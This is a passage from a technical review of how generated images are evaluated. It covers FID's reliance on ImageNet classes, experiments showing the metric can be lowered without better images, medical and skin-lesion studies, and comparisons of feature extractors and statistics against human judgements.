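3. Compute the weighted mean and covariance of the generated features:

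$$\mu_g(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \Sigma_g(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i - \mu_g)(f_i - \mu_g)^\top}{\sum_i w_i}$$

4. Compute the FID between these and the photographs' statistics, and move each $v_i$ slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 100,000 times, which took roughly 48 hours on one graphics card.
5. Draw 50,000 images from the 250,000, with replacement, choosing image $i$ with probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$, and compute the FID of this new set.

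The algorithm does not change the generator or the pixels. It lowered FID from 5.30 to 1.78 on FFHQ and by 42% to 72% on the other four datasets. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that a 60% improvement would normally count as a major breakthrough and be obvious to anyone looking at the images.

To see whether the images had improved, "The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" computes the Fréchet distance for the same sets with three other networks: the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, CLIP, and SwAV, which learned from images without labels.

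| Network | Random images | Top class matched | All features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

The gain carries over to the other ImageNet classifier, although the algorithm never used it, and mostly disappears on CLIP. Further controls exclude several other explanations:

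- **Discarding bad pictures.** The images with the smallest 10% of weights and those with the largest 10% both contained realistic faces and faces with obvious artefacts, in roughly equal proportions.
- **The form of the statistic.** The Kernel Inception Distance, which the algorithm did not optimise, fell by 87.5%. A version with a Gaussian-type kernel fell by 88.1%. The weakness therefore lies in the features and not in FID's use of means and covariances.
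- **Information beyond the classes.** Optimising the weights on the 1,000 class scores instead of the 2,048 features still brought FID down to 2.22.
- **Any classes at all.** In another version, the algorithm used only a list of the $N$ most probable classes for each image, without their probabilities. FID dropped quickly as $N$ grew and levelled off slightly above 1.78. With $N$ classes from the middle of the ranking, the effect was much smaller.

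A lower FID for a set with the right share of seat belts is partly justified, because a faithful generator should reproduce that share. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues accept that the results may have improved in some minor way. But a set that was much closer to the photographs in general should also have moved much closer on CLIP's features. CLIP's distance can reflect improvements in quality, since a difference of about 40% between two other sets of generated faces went with visibly better pictures.

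In *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*, Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on FFHQ with their own code. FID fell by 52.5%, while the Fréchet distance on DINOv2's features fell by only 1.5%.

### Faces and churches

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, questioned the use of ImageNet features to judge faces. They altered 10,000 CelebA photographs by adding random noise to every pixel, covering seven of 64 regions with a single colour taken from the face, or cutting each picture into 16 regions and twice swapping two of them at random.

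Liu and colleagues considered the noisy faces the best and the faces with exchanged regions the worst. FID gave the opposite order, with 76 for noise, 74 for covering and 71 for exchange. The researchers then used the face photographs to train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. The distance computed on its features was lowest for noise, higher for covering (21,417) and highest for exchange (38,609).

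This is weaker evidence against FID than it seems. The three FIDs lie within five points of each other, and the researchers chose the strength of each alteration, so slightly weaker noise might have reversed the order. They also describe no panel of raters. But the result fits the earlier finding that trained Inception features respond strongly to noise that people hardly notice. Averaging over positions can also hide errors in arrangement, such as exchanged regions.

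Liu and colleagues also found the mismatch with CIFAR-10's classes that Barratt and Sharma described. Inception-v3's most common prediction for 5,000 photographs labelled "bird" was fox squirrel, at 10.1%.

Veeramacheneni and colleagues illustrate the effect of categories with three portraits, two of one person and one of another. Inception-v3 classified one picture of the first person as "groom" and the other as "microphone". It also classified the picture of the second person as "microphone", and its features placed the two "microphone" pictures closest together.

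The *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* is an alternative that uses no trained network. It applies four fixed filters to an image, one that averages neighbouring pixels and three that take horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences. It then filters each result again, for four rounds in all, which splits the image into 4⁴ = 256 *packets* that each hold a different band of coarse or fine detail. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, every packet contains 16 by 16 positions in three colours, or 768 numbers. The program computes a Fréchet distance for each packet and averages the 256 results. It processes 1,923 images per second, compared with 526 for FID and 53 for the DINOv2 distance.

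Veeramacheneni and colleagues compared several generators on CelebA-HQ faces and LSUN churches. DDPM is the diffusion model of Ho, Jain and Abbeel, and StyleSwin is a GAN built on a transformer. Lower scores are better.

| Generator | Faces: FID | Faces: DINOv2 | Faces: wavelet | Churches: FID | Churches: DINOv2 | Churches: wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 19.1 | 341.8 | 4.70 | 9.5 | 454.4 | 3.55 |
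| StyleSwin | 23.3 | 255.4 | 1.53 | 3.2 | 436.0 | 2.84 |
| StyleGAN2 | 15.4 | 593.3 | 0.48 | 4.3 | 444.0 | 0.75 |

FID ranks StyleSwin below DDPM on faces and above it on churches. This reversal alone doesn't show that FID is wrong, because a generator can be good at churches and bad at faces. Veeramacheneni and colleagues therefore counted Inception-v3's top predictions. On faces, the predicted classes for DDPM's images matched those for the photographs better than StyleSwin's did, though the researchers judged StyleSwin's images to be better. On churches, the two generators had similar class counts. The DINOv2 distance ranks StyleSwin above DDPM on both datasets, which supports the researchers' explanation that the fringe classes made FID misleading on faces.

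The table is weaker evidence for the wavelet distance as a replacement. On faces, StyleGAN2 ranks first by the wavelet distance but last, by a wide margin, under DINOv2. The wavelet filters rearrange the information in the pixels without discarding any, so the part of the distance that comes from the means is the same as in pixel space, apart from a constant factor. The method avoids ImageNet's categories because it has no information about image content, and it also loses the tolerance of small shifts that made features attractive.

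### Retinal scans

Medical researchers often generate images to enlarge a small training set, and use FID to choose a generator. In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lower FID leads to a better diagnostic network, using colour photographs of the retina and cross-sectional eye scans made by optical coherence tomography.

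The photographs came from a glaucoma dataset with 78,537 healthy or mild cases for training but only 2,616 that needed referral. Wu and colleagues generated 75,921 images of the rare class to balance the two, trained two classifiers on the real and generated images together, and measured how well they recognised the rare class in unseen photographs. They did this for ten training checkpoints of StyleGAN3, a GAN, and for seven versions of a diffusion model called Medfusion with different numbers of sampling steps. For the scans, they used seven versions of a DDPM and measured how accurately two networks outlined the layers of the retina.

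They compared each generator's ranking by FID with its ranking by usefulness, using *Kendall's τ*. This takes every pair of versions, counts the pairs that the two rankings order alike and the pairs they order differently, and divides the difference by the total. Since low FID and high accuracy are both good, the ideal value is −1. The reported values of 0.69, −0.24 and −0.14 correspond to these counts:

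| Generator | Pairs of versions | Lower FID, better diagnostic network | Lower FID, worse diagnostic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, photographs | 45 | 7 | 38 |
| Medfusion, photographs | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| DDPM, scans | 21 | 12 | 9 |

For StyleGAN3, the relationship was significant but in the wrong direction. FID improved from 176 to 17 over the ten checkpoints, even though images from earlier checkpoints were usually more useful. For the diffusion models, the relationship was not significant. But with seven versions, the test could have found a significant relationship only if the rankings agreed on at least 18 of the 21 pairs, so it would have missed a moderate one.

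Wu and colleagues calculated six other measures, including distances based on CLIP and DINOv2, and these ranked the versions much as FID did, so changing the features did not help. The researchers do not claim to know the cause, but suggest a loss of variety, too few difficult cases, or images that don't match their labels. Any of these can make a set of realistic images less useful for training.

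### Skin lesions

Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) found a different result in a larger study of skin lesions, *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*. They trained a diffusion model on 8,012 photographs of seven types of lesion, then generated 275,472 images with 16 settings, which combined four stages of training with four strengths of guidance. They used each of 16 quality measures to select 8,012 of the images, trained a classifier on each selection, and tested it on 2,003 real photographs. Twelve of the measures rate individual images. The other four, including FID, rate a whole set, so for each of these the researchers took images from the setting that scored best on that measure.

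The researchers scored the classifiers with $F_2$, which combines *precision* $P$, here the share of the classifier's positive diagnoses that are correct, and *recall* $R$, the share of true cases it finds:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The score gives recall more weight because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. Averaged over the seven types, it was 0.511 for images chosen by FID, 0.485 for images chosen by the same distance on DINOv2 features, and 0.475 for random images. A classifier trained on the real photographs scored 0.542. FID was the best single measure overall, and Kumarasinghe and colleagues conclude that Wu and colleagues' finding does not hold in their setting.

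The average hides large differences between lesions. For vascular lesions, the images selected by FID scored 0.680, against 0.548 for random images. For dermatofibroma, a benign growth, they scored 0.137 against 0.156, so there was no measurable gain. The test set had only 23 photographs of dermatofibromas, so classifying one more or one fewer correctly changes the recall by about 4 percentage points.

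The classifier may have biased the results toward FID. The researchers trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the classifier depended on ImageNet features, as FID does. The comparison between Inception and DINOv2 is also narrow because it compares just the two settings selected with them, which differed only in guidance strength (1.0 and 1.5). With ResNet-50 as the classifier, FID's selection still beat random images, by 0.500 to 0.460, but its lead over DINOv2's selection was only 0.008 and not significant.

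Adding the selected images to the real training photographs is closer to how a clinic would use them. This raised the first classifier's score from 0.515 to 0.570 on 1,512 previously unused photographs, while adding random images raised it to 0.556. ResNet-50 scored 0.558 with or without FID's selection.

The setting with the best FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs, which could mean that it copied patients. Its images had a mean similarity of 0.878 to their nearest training photograph, on a scale where 1 is identical. The mean for new real photographs was 0.885, so there is no sign of widespread copying, though a few images could still be copies.

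### Extractors trained for the domain

If ImageNet's categories cause the trouble, one remedy is to train the feature extractor on the kind of image being judged. Other fields already match the extractor to the data. Lee and Kim describe how researchers score generated video with the Fréchet distance on a video network's features, and have begun to score generated protein structures with a protein model's features.

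For images, the results are mixed. Veeramacheneni and colleagues retrained Inception-v3 on CelebA, where each face has labels for 40 attributes. They used it to compare two face generators, one of them a GAN whose discriminator contains an ImageNet network. Standard FID had ranked the two in the opposite order to people, with distances of 6.36 and 7.64. With the retrained network the distances were 5.60 and 3.15, which reversed the ranking to match people's. They then tried the same with 3,600 photographs of wheat and rye labelled by nutrient deficiency. This time the retrained network ranked the generators in the same order as standard FID, though people slightly preferred the lower-ranked one. Veeramacheneni and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size.

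More data does not guarantee a better extractor. In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) compared four networks trained on RadImageNet, a public collection of 1.35 million labelled medical scans, with seven trained on ImageNet. They used each network to rank 16 versions of StyleGAN2, which were trained with four methods to generate chest X-rays, liver scans, brain scans and heart scans. Five medical specialists judged the images.

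The ImageNet networks' rankings mostly matched one another and the specialists' judgments, while the RadImageNet networks' rankings differed from one another. On liver scans, the RadImageNet networks ranked one training method among the worst, even though the specialists rated it best by every measure and RadImageNet contains about 300,000 scans of the same type. On chest X-rays, one of them ranked first a generator whose images, according to a radiologist, often had visibly distorted anatomy.

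The positive finding is less firm. SwAV matched the specialists' ratings most closely across all 16 generators, with a correlation of 0.475. Woodland and colleagues call this correlation significant, but its p-value of 0.064 is above the 0.05 threshold they set.

Woodland and colleagues suggest that a network trained to detect disease may focus on small regions of a scan, so its features may be a poor measure of the whole image. This would be the seat-belt problem with different labels. But labels are not the only cause, since Wu and colleagues had no more success with RETFound, which was trained to fill in missing parts of retinal images, without diagnoses. On the StyleGAN3 images, RETFound's τ was 0.64, almost as bad as FID's 0.69.

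Domain-trained extractors also make results harder to compare. Distances from two extractors are on different scales, and Liu and colleagues, who advocated domain-trained extractors, stressed that researchers should compare generators only with the same one. Even two public versions of Inception-v3 gave substantially different scores for the same StyleGAN2 faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 5.30 with the TensorFlow version and 3.69 with the PyTorch version.

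An extractor that a research group trains on its own data and does not publish is worse still, because nobody else can repeat the measurement. Woodland and colleagues point out that the generator's designers then also design the measure used to judge it, and they recommend that researchers test and publish every distance they use to compare medical generators.

Fréchet distances computed on different networks have different scales. *AdvFD* (2026) therefore computes the distance on the features of six public networks and divides each result by the distance that ImageNet's validation photographs get on the same network. That reference value is 1.68 for Inception, 5.60 for CLIP and 0.04 for MAE. A generator with a distance of 3.36 on Inception and 11.20 on CLIP scores 2 on both, and the six results can be averaged. The networks can still rank generators differently, and the six were chosen for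 generators trained on ImageNet.

Ristori and colleagues avoid outside extractors altogether. For each generator, they train a new ResNet-18 (or a smaller network for tiny images) to tell 45,000 of its images from 45,000 photographs. This is a classifier two-sample test on pixels, whose accuracy Lopez-Paz and Oquab had found to be close to 100% for every generator. Ristori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity $s$, which measures how strongly the classifier's decision depends on individual pixels, and combine it with the accuracy $a$:

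$$\text{score} = a + a^{100}(1 - s)$$

The factor $a^{100}$ is 0.37 for an accuracy of 99% but less than 0.0001 for 90%, so the second term matters only when the accuracy is close to 100%. Evaluating a generator takes about 35 minutes, compared with 25 for the DINOv2 distance. The drawbacks are that a different classifier judges each generator and that the scaling of $s$ depends on the network's design.

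### Where FID remains useful

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do not recommend abandoning FID. They say that a high FID is a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and that the metric is highly dependable for tracking progress within one training run. They add that when adjusting a model's settings lowers FID, the pictures generally improve too, even if FID was already low. They base part of this on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, not on an experiment.

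The risk arises in comparisons between generators with different architectures or training methods. If one happens to reproduce the fringe features better, it can have a much lower FID without producing better pictures. A generator's tendency to reproduce these features probably changes less within a single training run. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues advise particular care when a generator's training involves an ImageNet network. As a partial solution, they recommend confirming any improvement with a Fréchet distance on features from a network that did not learn ImageNet's labels, such as CLIP or SwAV.

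Their advice concerns how good the pictures look. The ten StyleGAN3 checkpoints in the retinal study came from ordinary training, in which FID fell as it should. A developer who stopped at the lowest FID would have chosen the checkpoint closest to the real photographs by all seven measures, but an earlier one would probably have been better for training a glaucoma classifier.

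## Agreement with human judges

Most image generators make pictures for people to look at, so researchers test a score by checking whether it ranks generators as people would. This requires a reliable way to collect human judgments.

### Measuring human judgement

The most common task is a *real-or-fake trial*. A participant sees one image, either a photograph or the output of a generator, and decides which it is. The *human error rate* is the share of wrong answers. It is 0% when people always answer correctly and 50% when they can only guess.

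Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, turned this task into a standard procedure. For each generator, each of 30 paid participants judged 50 photographs and 50 generated images, with no time limit. To qualify, they had to correctly identify at least 65% of the photographs and 65% of the generated images in a separate test. Testing one generator cost about $60. In a second version, a program showed each image briefly, starting at half a second. It shortened the time after correct answers and lengthened it after mistakes, to find the shortest exposure at which the participant could still tell the two kinds apart. Both versions ranked the face generators in the same order, but the timed one cost six times as much.

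A real-or-fake trial is a classifier two-sample test with a person as the classifier, so the earlier bound on the total variation distance (TV) applies. If people's error rate is $h$, the TV between photographs and generated images is at least $1 - 2h$, or 0.4 for an error rate of 30%. The true TV is usually much larger, because generated images contain traces that people miss but trained networks can detect. For judging realism, it is useful that people miss these traces, because then only the differences a viewer would notice affect the result.

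An error rate above 50% means that people call generated images real more often than photographs. StyleGAN's faces at 64 by 64 pixels had an error rate of 50.7% in Zhou and colleagues' test, where participants called 62.2% of the generated faces and 60.7% of the photographs real.

In a *pairwise preference* test, participants see two images side by side and choose the one that looks better. The test is good at detecting small differences, especially when both images show the same subject. But the result is only relative, so the preferred image may still look fake. The number of pairings also grows quickly with the number of generators. Comparing 11 generators with each other takes 55 pairings, whereas comparing each one with photographs takes 11.

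Neither task measures variety, because people judge one image or one pair at a time. Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN's large faces with and without *truncation*, a setting that keeps the generator's input close to the average and so produces more typical faces. Truncation raised the human error rate from 19.0% to 27.6%, but the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) got worse, from 4.4 to 13.8. Both results can be correct, because each face looked more convincing while the set covered less of the variety in real faces. The tasks also don't detect when a generator copies its training images. When a score disagrees with people, a researcher has to rule out differences in variety and copying before treating the disagreement as a fault in the score.

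### A comparison of 41 generators

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran the largest study of this kind up to that time. They tested 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ faces and 8 on LSUN bedrooms. The generators included GANs, diffusion models and several other designs. For each one, they used the published version with the lowest FID and generated 100,000 images, except for a few models where they used published sets of 50,000.

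The study collected more than 207,000 responses from 1,036 people. At least 25 people judged each generator, and nobody judged more than one. After 40 practice trials, each participant saw 100 photographs and 100 generated images in random order, without a time limit, knowing that half were real. The program showed them the correct answer after every trial. Salimans and colleagues had found that such feedback makes people better at spotting flaws, and Stein and colleagues wanted participants to be as accurate as possible. In preliminary experiments, error rates in the first and second halves of the test did not differ significantly, so most of the learning probably happened during practice.

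The table lists some of the results, in order of FID. The human error rates have standard errors between 1 and 2 percentage points.

| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet: StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet: GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| ImageNet: LDM | diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ImageNet: ADM | diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
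| ImageNet: DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |
| Bedrooms: Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
| Bedrooms: ADM | diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| Bedrooms: Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
| Bedrooms: iDDPM | diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% |

DiT and StyleGAN-XL have almost the same FID, but people mistook DiT's images for real ones almost twice as often. On bedrooms, the generator with the best FID was among the three least convincing to people. Diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than GANs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. On faces, the two types fooled people about equally often, though only one diffusion model was tested.

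Across the 11 ImageNet generators, the correlation between FID and human error is 0.37, whereas a good metric would have a correlation close to −1. The correlation is positive because of the strongly guided DiT, whose high FID is partly justified, since strong guidance reduces variety. Without this model, the correlation is −0.03, so FID gives practically no information about human error on the other ten generators.

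On CIFAR-10, FID follows human judgement closely, with a correlation of −0.96. The correlation is still −0.87 among the eight generators with an FID below 5, so it is not due only to a few very poor generators. Stein and colleagues call CIFAR-10 simplistic because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

### Replacing the feature extractor

Stein and colleagues then calculated 17 measures for every generator, including FID, the kernel distance, precision, recall, density and coverage. They repeated most of these measures on the features of nine networks. On Inception-v3's features, none of the common measures correlated strongly with human error outside CIFAR-10. The correlations were much stronger on other networks' features, as the table shows for eight of the nine.

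| Extractor | Design | Training images | Trained with | Agreement with people beyond CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | labels | poor |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | ImageNet, full collection | labels | poor |
| SwAV | convolutional | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | images alone | poor |
| SimCLRv2 | convolutional | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | images alone | poor |
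| MAE | transformer | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | images alone | much better |
| CLIP, large version | transformer | web images | captions | much better |
| DINOv2 | transformer | 142 million selected images | images alone | much better |
| DreamSim | three combined networks | mixed | human similarity judgements, after pretraining | much better, except on ImageNet |

ConvNeXt did not solve the problem, although it is a larger, more modern supervised network than Inception and learned from more labelled photographs and many more categories. SwAV did relatively poorly even though Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had recommended it, alongside CLIP, as a check on FID. Network size also matters within a family. A small version of CLIP agreed with people much less than the large one did, and the smallest DINOv2 agreed less than the other three.

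Stein and colleagues recommend the large version of DINOv2, which restored agreement with human judges on ImageNet and bedroom images. Computing its features for 50,000 images takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card. The next smaller version is nearly as good and takes four minutes.

The researchers also used Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' method to produce heat maps of which parts of an image influence the Fréchet distance. The maps for Inception and ConvNeXt often highlighted only the object that the classifier named. CLIP's maps concentrated on a few main objects, such as a bed or the lips and eyes of a face, while DINOv2's covered the main objects and the structure of the whole picture. These maps illustrate the difference but are weaker evidence than the correlations, because the researchers interpreted them by eye.

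### Variety, rarity and copying

FID responds to variety and people do not, so the diffusion models might have earned their poor FIDs by being convincing but repetitive. To check this, Stein and colleagues measured variety with the *Vendi score*. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between $n$ images, where each image has similarity 1 with itself, and uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$:

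$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is roughly the number of distinct images. Suppose a set contains two identical images of a dog and two identical images of a cat, and the dog and cat images have similarity 0. The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.

Sets of 100 real photographs from a single ImageNet category had an average variety score of 15.9, measured on DINOv2's features. DiT scored 14.2 and the strongly guided DiT 5.6. GigaGAN's images were much less varied than those of most of the diffusion models, yet it had a better FID than all but one of them. Lack of variety therefore does not explain why FID ranked diffusion models below GANs. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2's features did penalise the guided DiT, ranking it below the ordinary version, although people found the guided version more convincing. Stein and colleagues note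 that this distance still puts more weight on realism than on variety.

The second possible explanation is that participants mistook unusual pictures for fake ones, which would lower the error rate of a generator that includes rare subjects. If so, they should also have called unusual photographs fake. The researchers compared the share of people who called each photograph fake with its *rarity score*, which is high for images in sparsely populated regions of feature space. On ImageNet and the faces, the two were unrelated. On bedrooms there was a small correlation of 0.10 with DINOv2's features, but it disappeared after the researchers removed the 6% of photographs most often called fake, some of which were in fact computer-rendered rooms. On CIFAR-10, a correlation of 0.22 remained with Inception's features, but none did with DINOv2's.

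Copying training images would improve both the human error rate and the Fréchet distance, so Stein and colleagues also checked for it. By comparing pixels, they found copied training images from most of the CIFAR-10 generators but no conclusive cases on the other three datasets. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT's images were close imitations of a particular ImageNet photograph. Three automatic measures of copying proved unreliable. Two of them gave almost the same values when the researchers replaced the training images with test images, which the generators could not have copied.

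### How independent DINOv2 is of ImageNet

DINOv2 was trained without labels. Two versions of the network process different crops of the same picture, and one learns to predict the other's output. It also learns to predict features for parts of the picture that are hidden from it. This training doesn't reward the network for sorting pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include bow ties, so there is no particular reason to expect it to represent a portrait by its bow tie.

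Its training images, however, depend heavily on ImageNet. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, began with a number of curated datasets and searched over a billion web images for pictures similar to those in them. The network that measured the similarity had itself trained on ImageNet's full collection, without labels. Of the 142.1 million images in the final set:

- 14.2 million are ImageNet's full collection;
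- 56.8 million are web images similar to pictures in that collection;
- 41.0 million are web images similar to pictures in the 1,000-category training set.

Together these make up 79% of the set. DINOv2 is therefore independent of ImageNet's labels but not of its choice of subjects. It may be worse at representing things that are rare in ImageNet, though the set also includes landmarks, street scenes, works of art and other material.

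Web images make up almost nine tenths of DINOv2's training set, and Oquab and colleagues blurred identifiable faces in them. The blurring could make DINOv2 a poorer judge of faces, but no experiment has tested this. Stein and colleagues' results on FFHQ, a dataset of faces, are consistent with it, because the Fréchet distance on DINOv2's features correlates with human error at only −0.50, which is not significant. However, the correlation for the same distance on Inception's features is not significant there either.

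MAE learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images using only ImageNet's 1,000-category photographs, yet it agreed with people far better than Inception did, so the photographs alone do not cause Inception's disagreement with people.

### CLIP features with MMD

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, in *Rethinking FID* (2024), proposed replacing both the features and the statistic. Their measure, CMMD, takes features from a large version of CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and compares them by the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel:

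$$k(x,y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad \sigma = 10$$

They multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

One comparison with human judgement used Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture in several rounds. One version ran the full 24 rounds, then eight more to increase the resolution. The other stopped early, running 20 rounds and then three to increase the resolution. Both received the same 1,633 prompts and the same random seeds, so that paired images had similar content. Three people judged every pair, and a version won the pair when at least two of them preferred its image.

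| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| Kernel Inception Distance (KID) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for the last three rows, so FID and KID were both better for the version that people rejected. This shows that FID can be badly wrong, but not how often, because the comparison covers one pair of settings of a single model. Also, people judged images generated from the 1,633 prompts, while the distances were calculated from a different set, generated from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

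Jayasumana and colleagues ran a distortion experiment that needed no human raters, since the damage was plain. They used VQGAN, a network that encodes a picture as a grid of entries from a fixed dictionary of visual patterns and then rebuilds the picture from them. They encoded Muse's images, replaced each entry with a random one with probability $p$, and rebuilt the images. At $p = 0.2$ the images were visibly damaged, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD got worse, from 0.721 to 1.190. They repeated the procedure on the COCO photographs and compared the results with the clean originals. FID again improved over the first few levels of damage, and a difference in subject matter could not be the cause because both sets showed the same scenes.

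FID responds properly to blur and simple noise. The researchers suggest that it fails when dictionary entries are replaced because this is more complex damage. FID also rose in the last two of 100 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion, while CMMD kept improving.

Jayasumana and colleagues blame the Fréchet distance as well as Inception. The formula gives the true distance between two distributions only if both are normal, and three standard tests reject this for Inception's features of COCO photographs. CLIP's features fail the same tests, which is why the researchers chose MMD. In practice, this advantage may be smaller than it seems. CLIP's vectors usually have length 1, and if so, $\lVert x-y\rVert^2$ is at most 4 and the exponent lies between −0.02 and 0. The kernel is then almost exactly $1 - \lVert x-y\rVert^2/200$, and

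$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2}{100}$$

With such vectors, CMMD would do little more than compare the average CLIP features of the two sets. It would use less information about the distributions than FID does, and its success would come from the CLIP features.

CMMD takes less computation than FID. Once the features of 30,000 images had been extracted, the Fréchet distance took seven seconds on one processor and MMD took 0.07 seconds. CMMD also gave consistent values with small sets of images, while FID needed sets of more than 20,000.

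### Features, statistic or supervision

Jayasumana and colleagues changed both the features and the statistic, so CMMD's success does not show which change mattered. KID is a partial control because it applies a form of MMD to Inception's features, and it was wrong in the same way as FID.

Stein and colleagues varied the network and the distance measure separately. For any one network, the Fréchet distance, the kernel distance, and Chong and Forsyth's estimate of the Fréchet distance for unlimited images gave nearly the same ranking of generators. Changing the network altered the ranking greatly.

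Ristori and colleagues used the same human error rates in their October 2026 study of saliency maps, leaving out one generator of bedroom images. The table gives the correlation of each measure with human error, where −1 is ideal. "Own classifier" means features from the network they trained for each generator to tell its images from photographs.

| Features | Statistic | Bedrooms (7 generators) | Faces (9) | ImageNet (11) | CIFAR-10 (13) |
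|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Fréchet | −0.15 | −0.61 | 0.37 | −0.96 |
| Inception-v3 | MMD, cubic kernel | −0.02 | −0.60 | 0.47 | −0.95 |
| SimCLRv2 | Fréchet | −0.54 | 0.19 | 0.52 | −0.37 |
| DINOv2 | Fréchet | −0.93 | −0.50 | −0.76 | −0.98 |
| DINOv2 | MMD, cubic kernel | −0.92 | −0.47 | −0.78 | −0.96 |
| DINOv2 | MMD, Gaussian kernel | −0.95 | −0.79 | −0.46 | −0.93 |
| CLIP | MMD, Gaussian kernel (CMMD) | −0.98 | −0.20 | −0.67 | −0.96 |
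| Own classifier | Fréchet | −0.77 | −0.49 | −0.32 | −0.83 |
| Own classifier | MMD, Gaussian kernel | −0.97 | −0.58 | −0.54 | −0.71 |
| None | Ristori and colleagues' score | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.77 |

With so few generators, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it is stronger than about −0.75 on bedrooms, −0.67 on faces, −0.60 on ImageNet and −0.55 on CIFAR-10.

Replacing Inception with DINOv2 changes the correlation on bedrooms from −0.15 to −0.93 and on ImageNet from 0.37 to −0.76. Replacing the Fréchet distance with the cubic kernel changes the correlations for these two networks by at most 0.13. The Gaussian kernel makes a larger difference with DINOv2's features, improving agreement on faces but worsening it on ImageNet. Both changes could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.50 across nine generators runs from about −0.87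 to 0.25. The features are thus the main source of the disagreement, and the data do not show that either statistic is better. Chen's noise images still expose a weakness of the Fréchet distance, but ordinary generators seldom benefit from it.

The role of supervision is less certain. Both supervised networks in Stein and colleagues' study agreed poorly with people, but so did SwAV and SimCLRv2, which learned without labels. Removing the labels is therefore not enough to produce agreement. SimCLRv2 also came last when Stein and colleagues tested the networks on the human judgements of distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues collected. SwAV and SimCLRv2 learn to give the same features to differently cropped and recoloured copies of a picture, so their features may also ignore flaws that people notice.

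Network architecture is another possible cause. The four networks that agreed poorly in the table of extractors are all convolutional, while MAE, CLIP and DINOv2 are transformers, whose layers can combine information from distant parts of a picture. The study included no supervised transformer, so it cannot separate the effect of labels from that of architecture. The ninth network, data2vec, is also a transformer, trained on ImageNet's photographs without labels, but Stein and colleagues do not list it among those that agreed well.

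Ristori and colleagues' own score, which combines a classifier's accuracy with the size of its saliency values, is the only measure in the table with a significant correlation on all four datasets. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the researchers made some of their choices using the same human data. They summarised each saliency map by its median, which worked best out of eight options. With the mean, the correlation on ImageNet weakens to −0.58 and is no longer significant. Three of the five alternative methods of computing the maps also failed to produce strong agreement. A test on new generators and new participants would show how much of the advantage remains.

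### Faces and textures

Faces remain the hardest case for measures based on pretrained features. *GICDM* (2026) compared Stein and colleagues' human data with measures based on distances between feature vectors, using DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. It omits the results for FFHQ, a dataset of faces, because the measures did not correlate significantly with the human data. It also omits the results for Inception-v3 and VGG16, because almost no measure computed on their features correlated significantly on any dataset.

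Agreement was better in a later experiment that followed a single training run. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, trained one GAN on face photographs and saved it at 24 stages, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. They showed 20 participants 720 photographs and 720 generated faces, 30 from each stage, for 350 milliseconds each. The lower the FID, the more often people took the faces for real. In the fitted model, each additional point of FID multiplied the odds of the answer "real" by about 0.73, which would lower a 50% chance of that answer to about 42%. People also took longer to identify fakes from the better stages, which suggests they were less sure. Participants took faces from the best stages for real more often than they did the photographs, partly because the researchers had used truncation.

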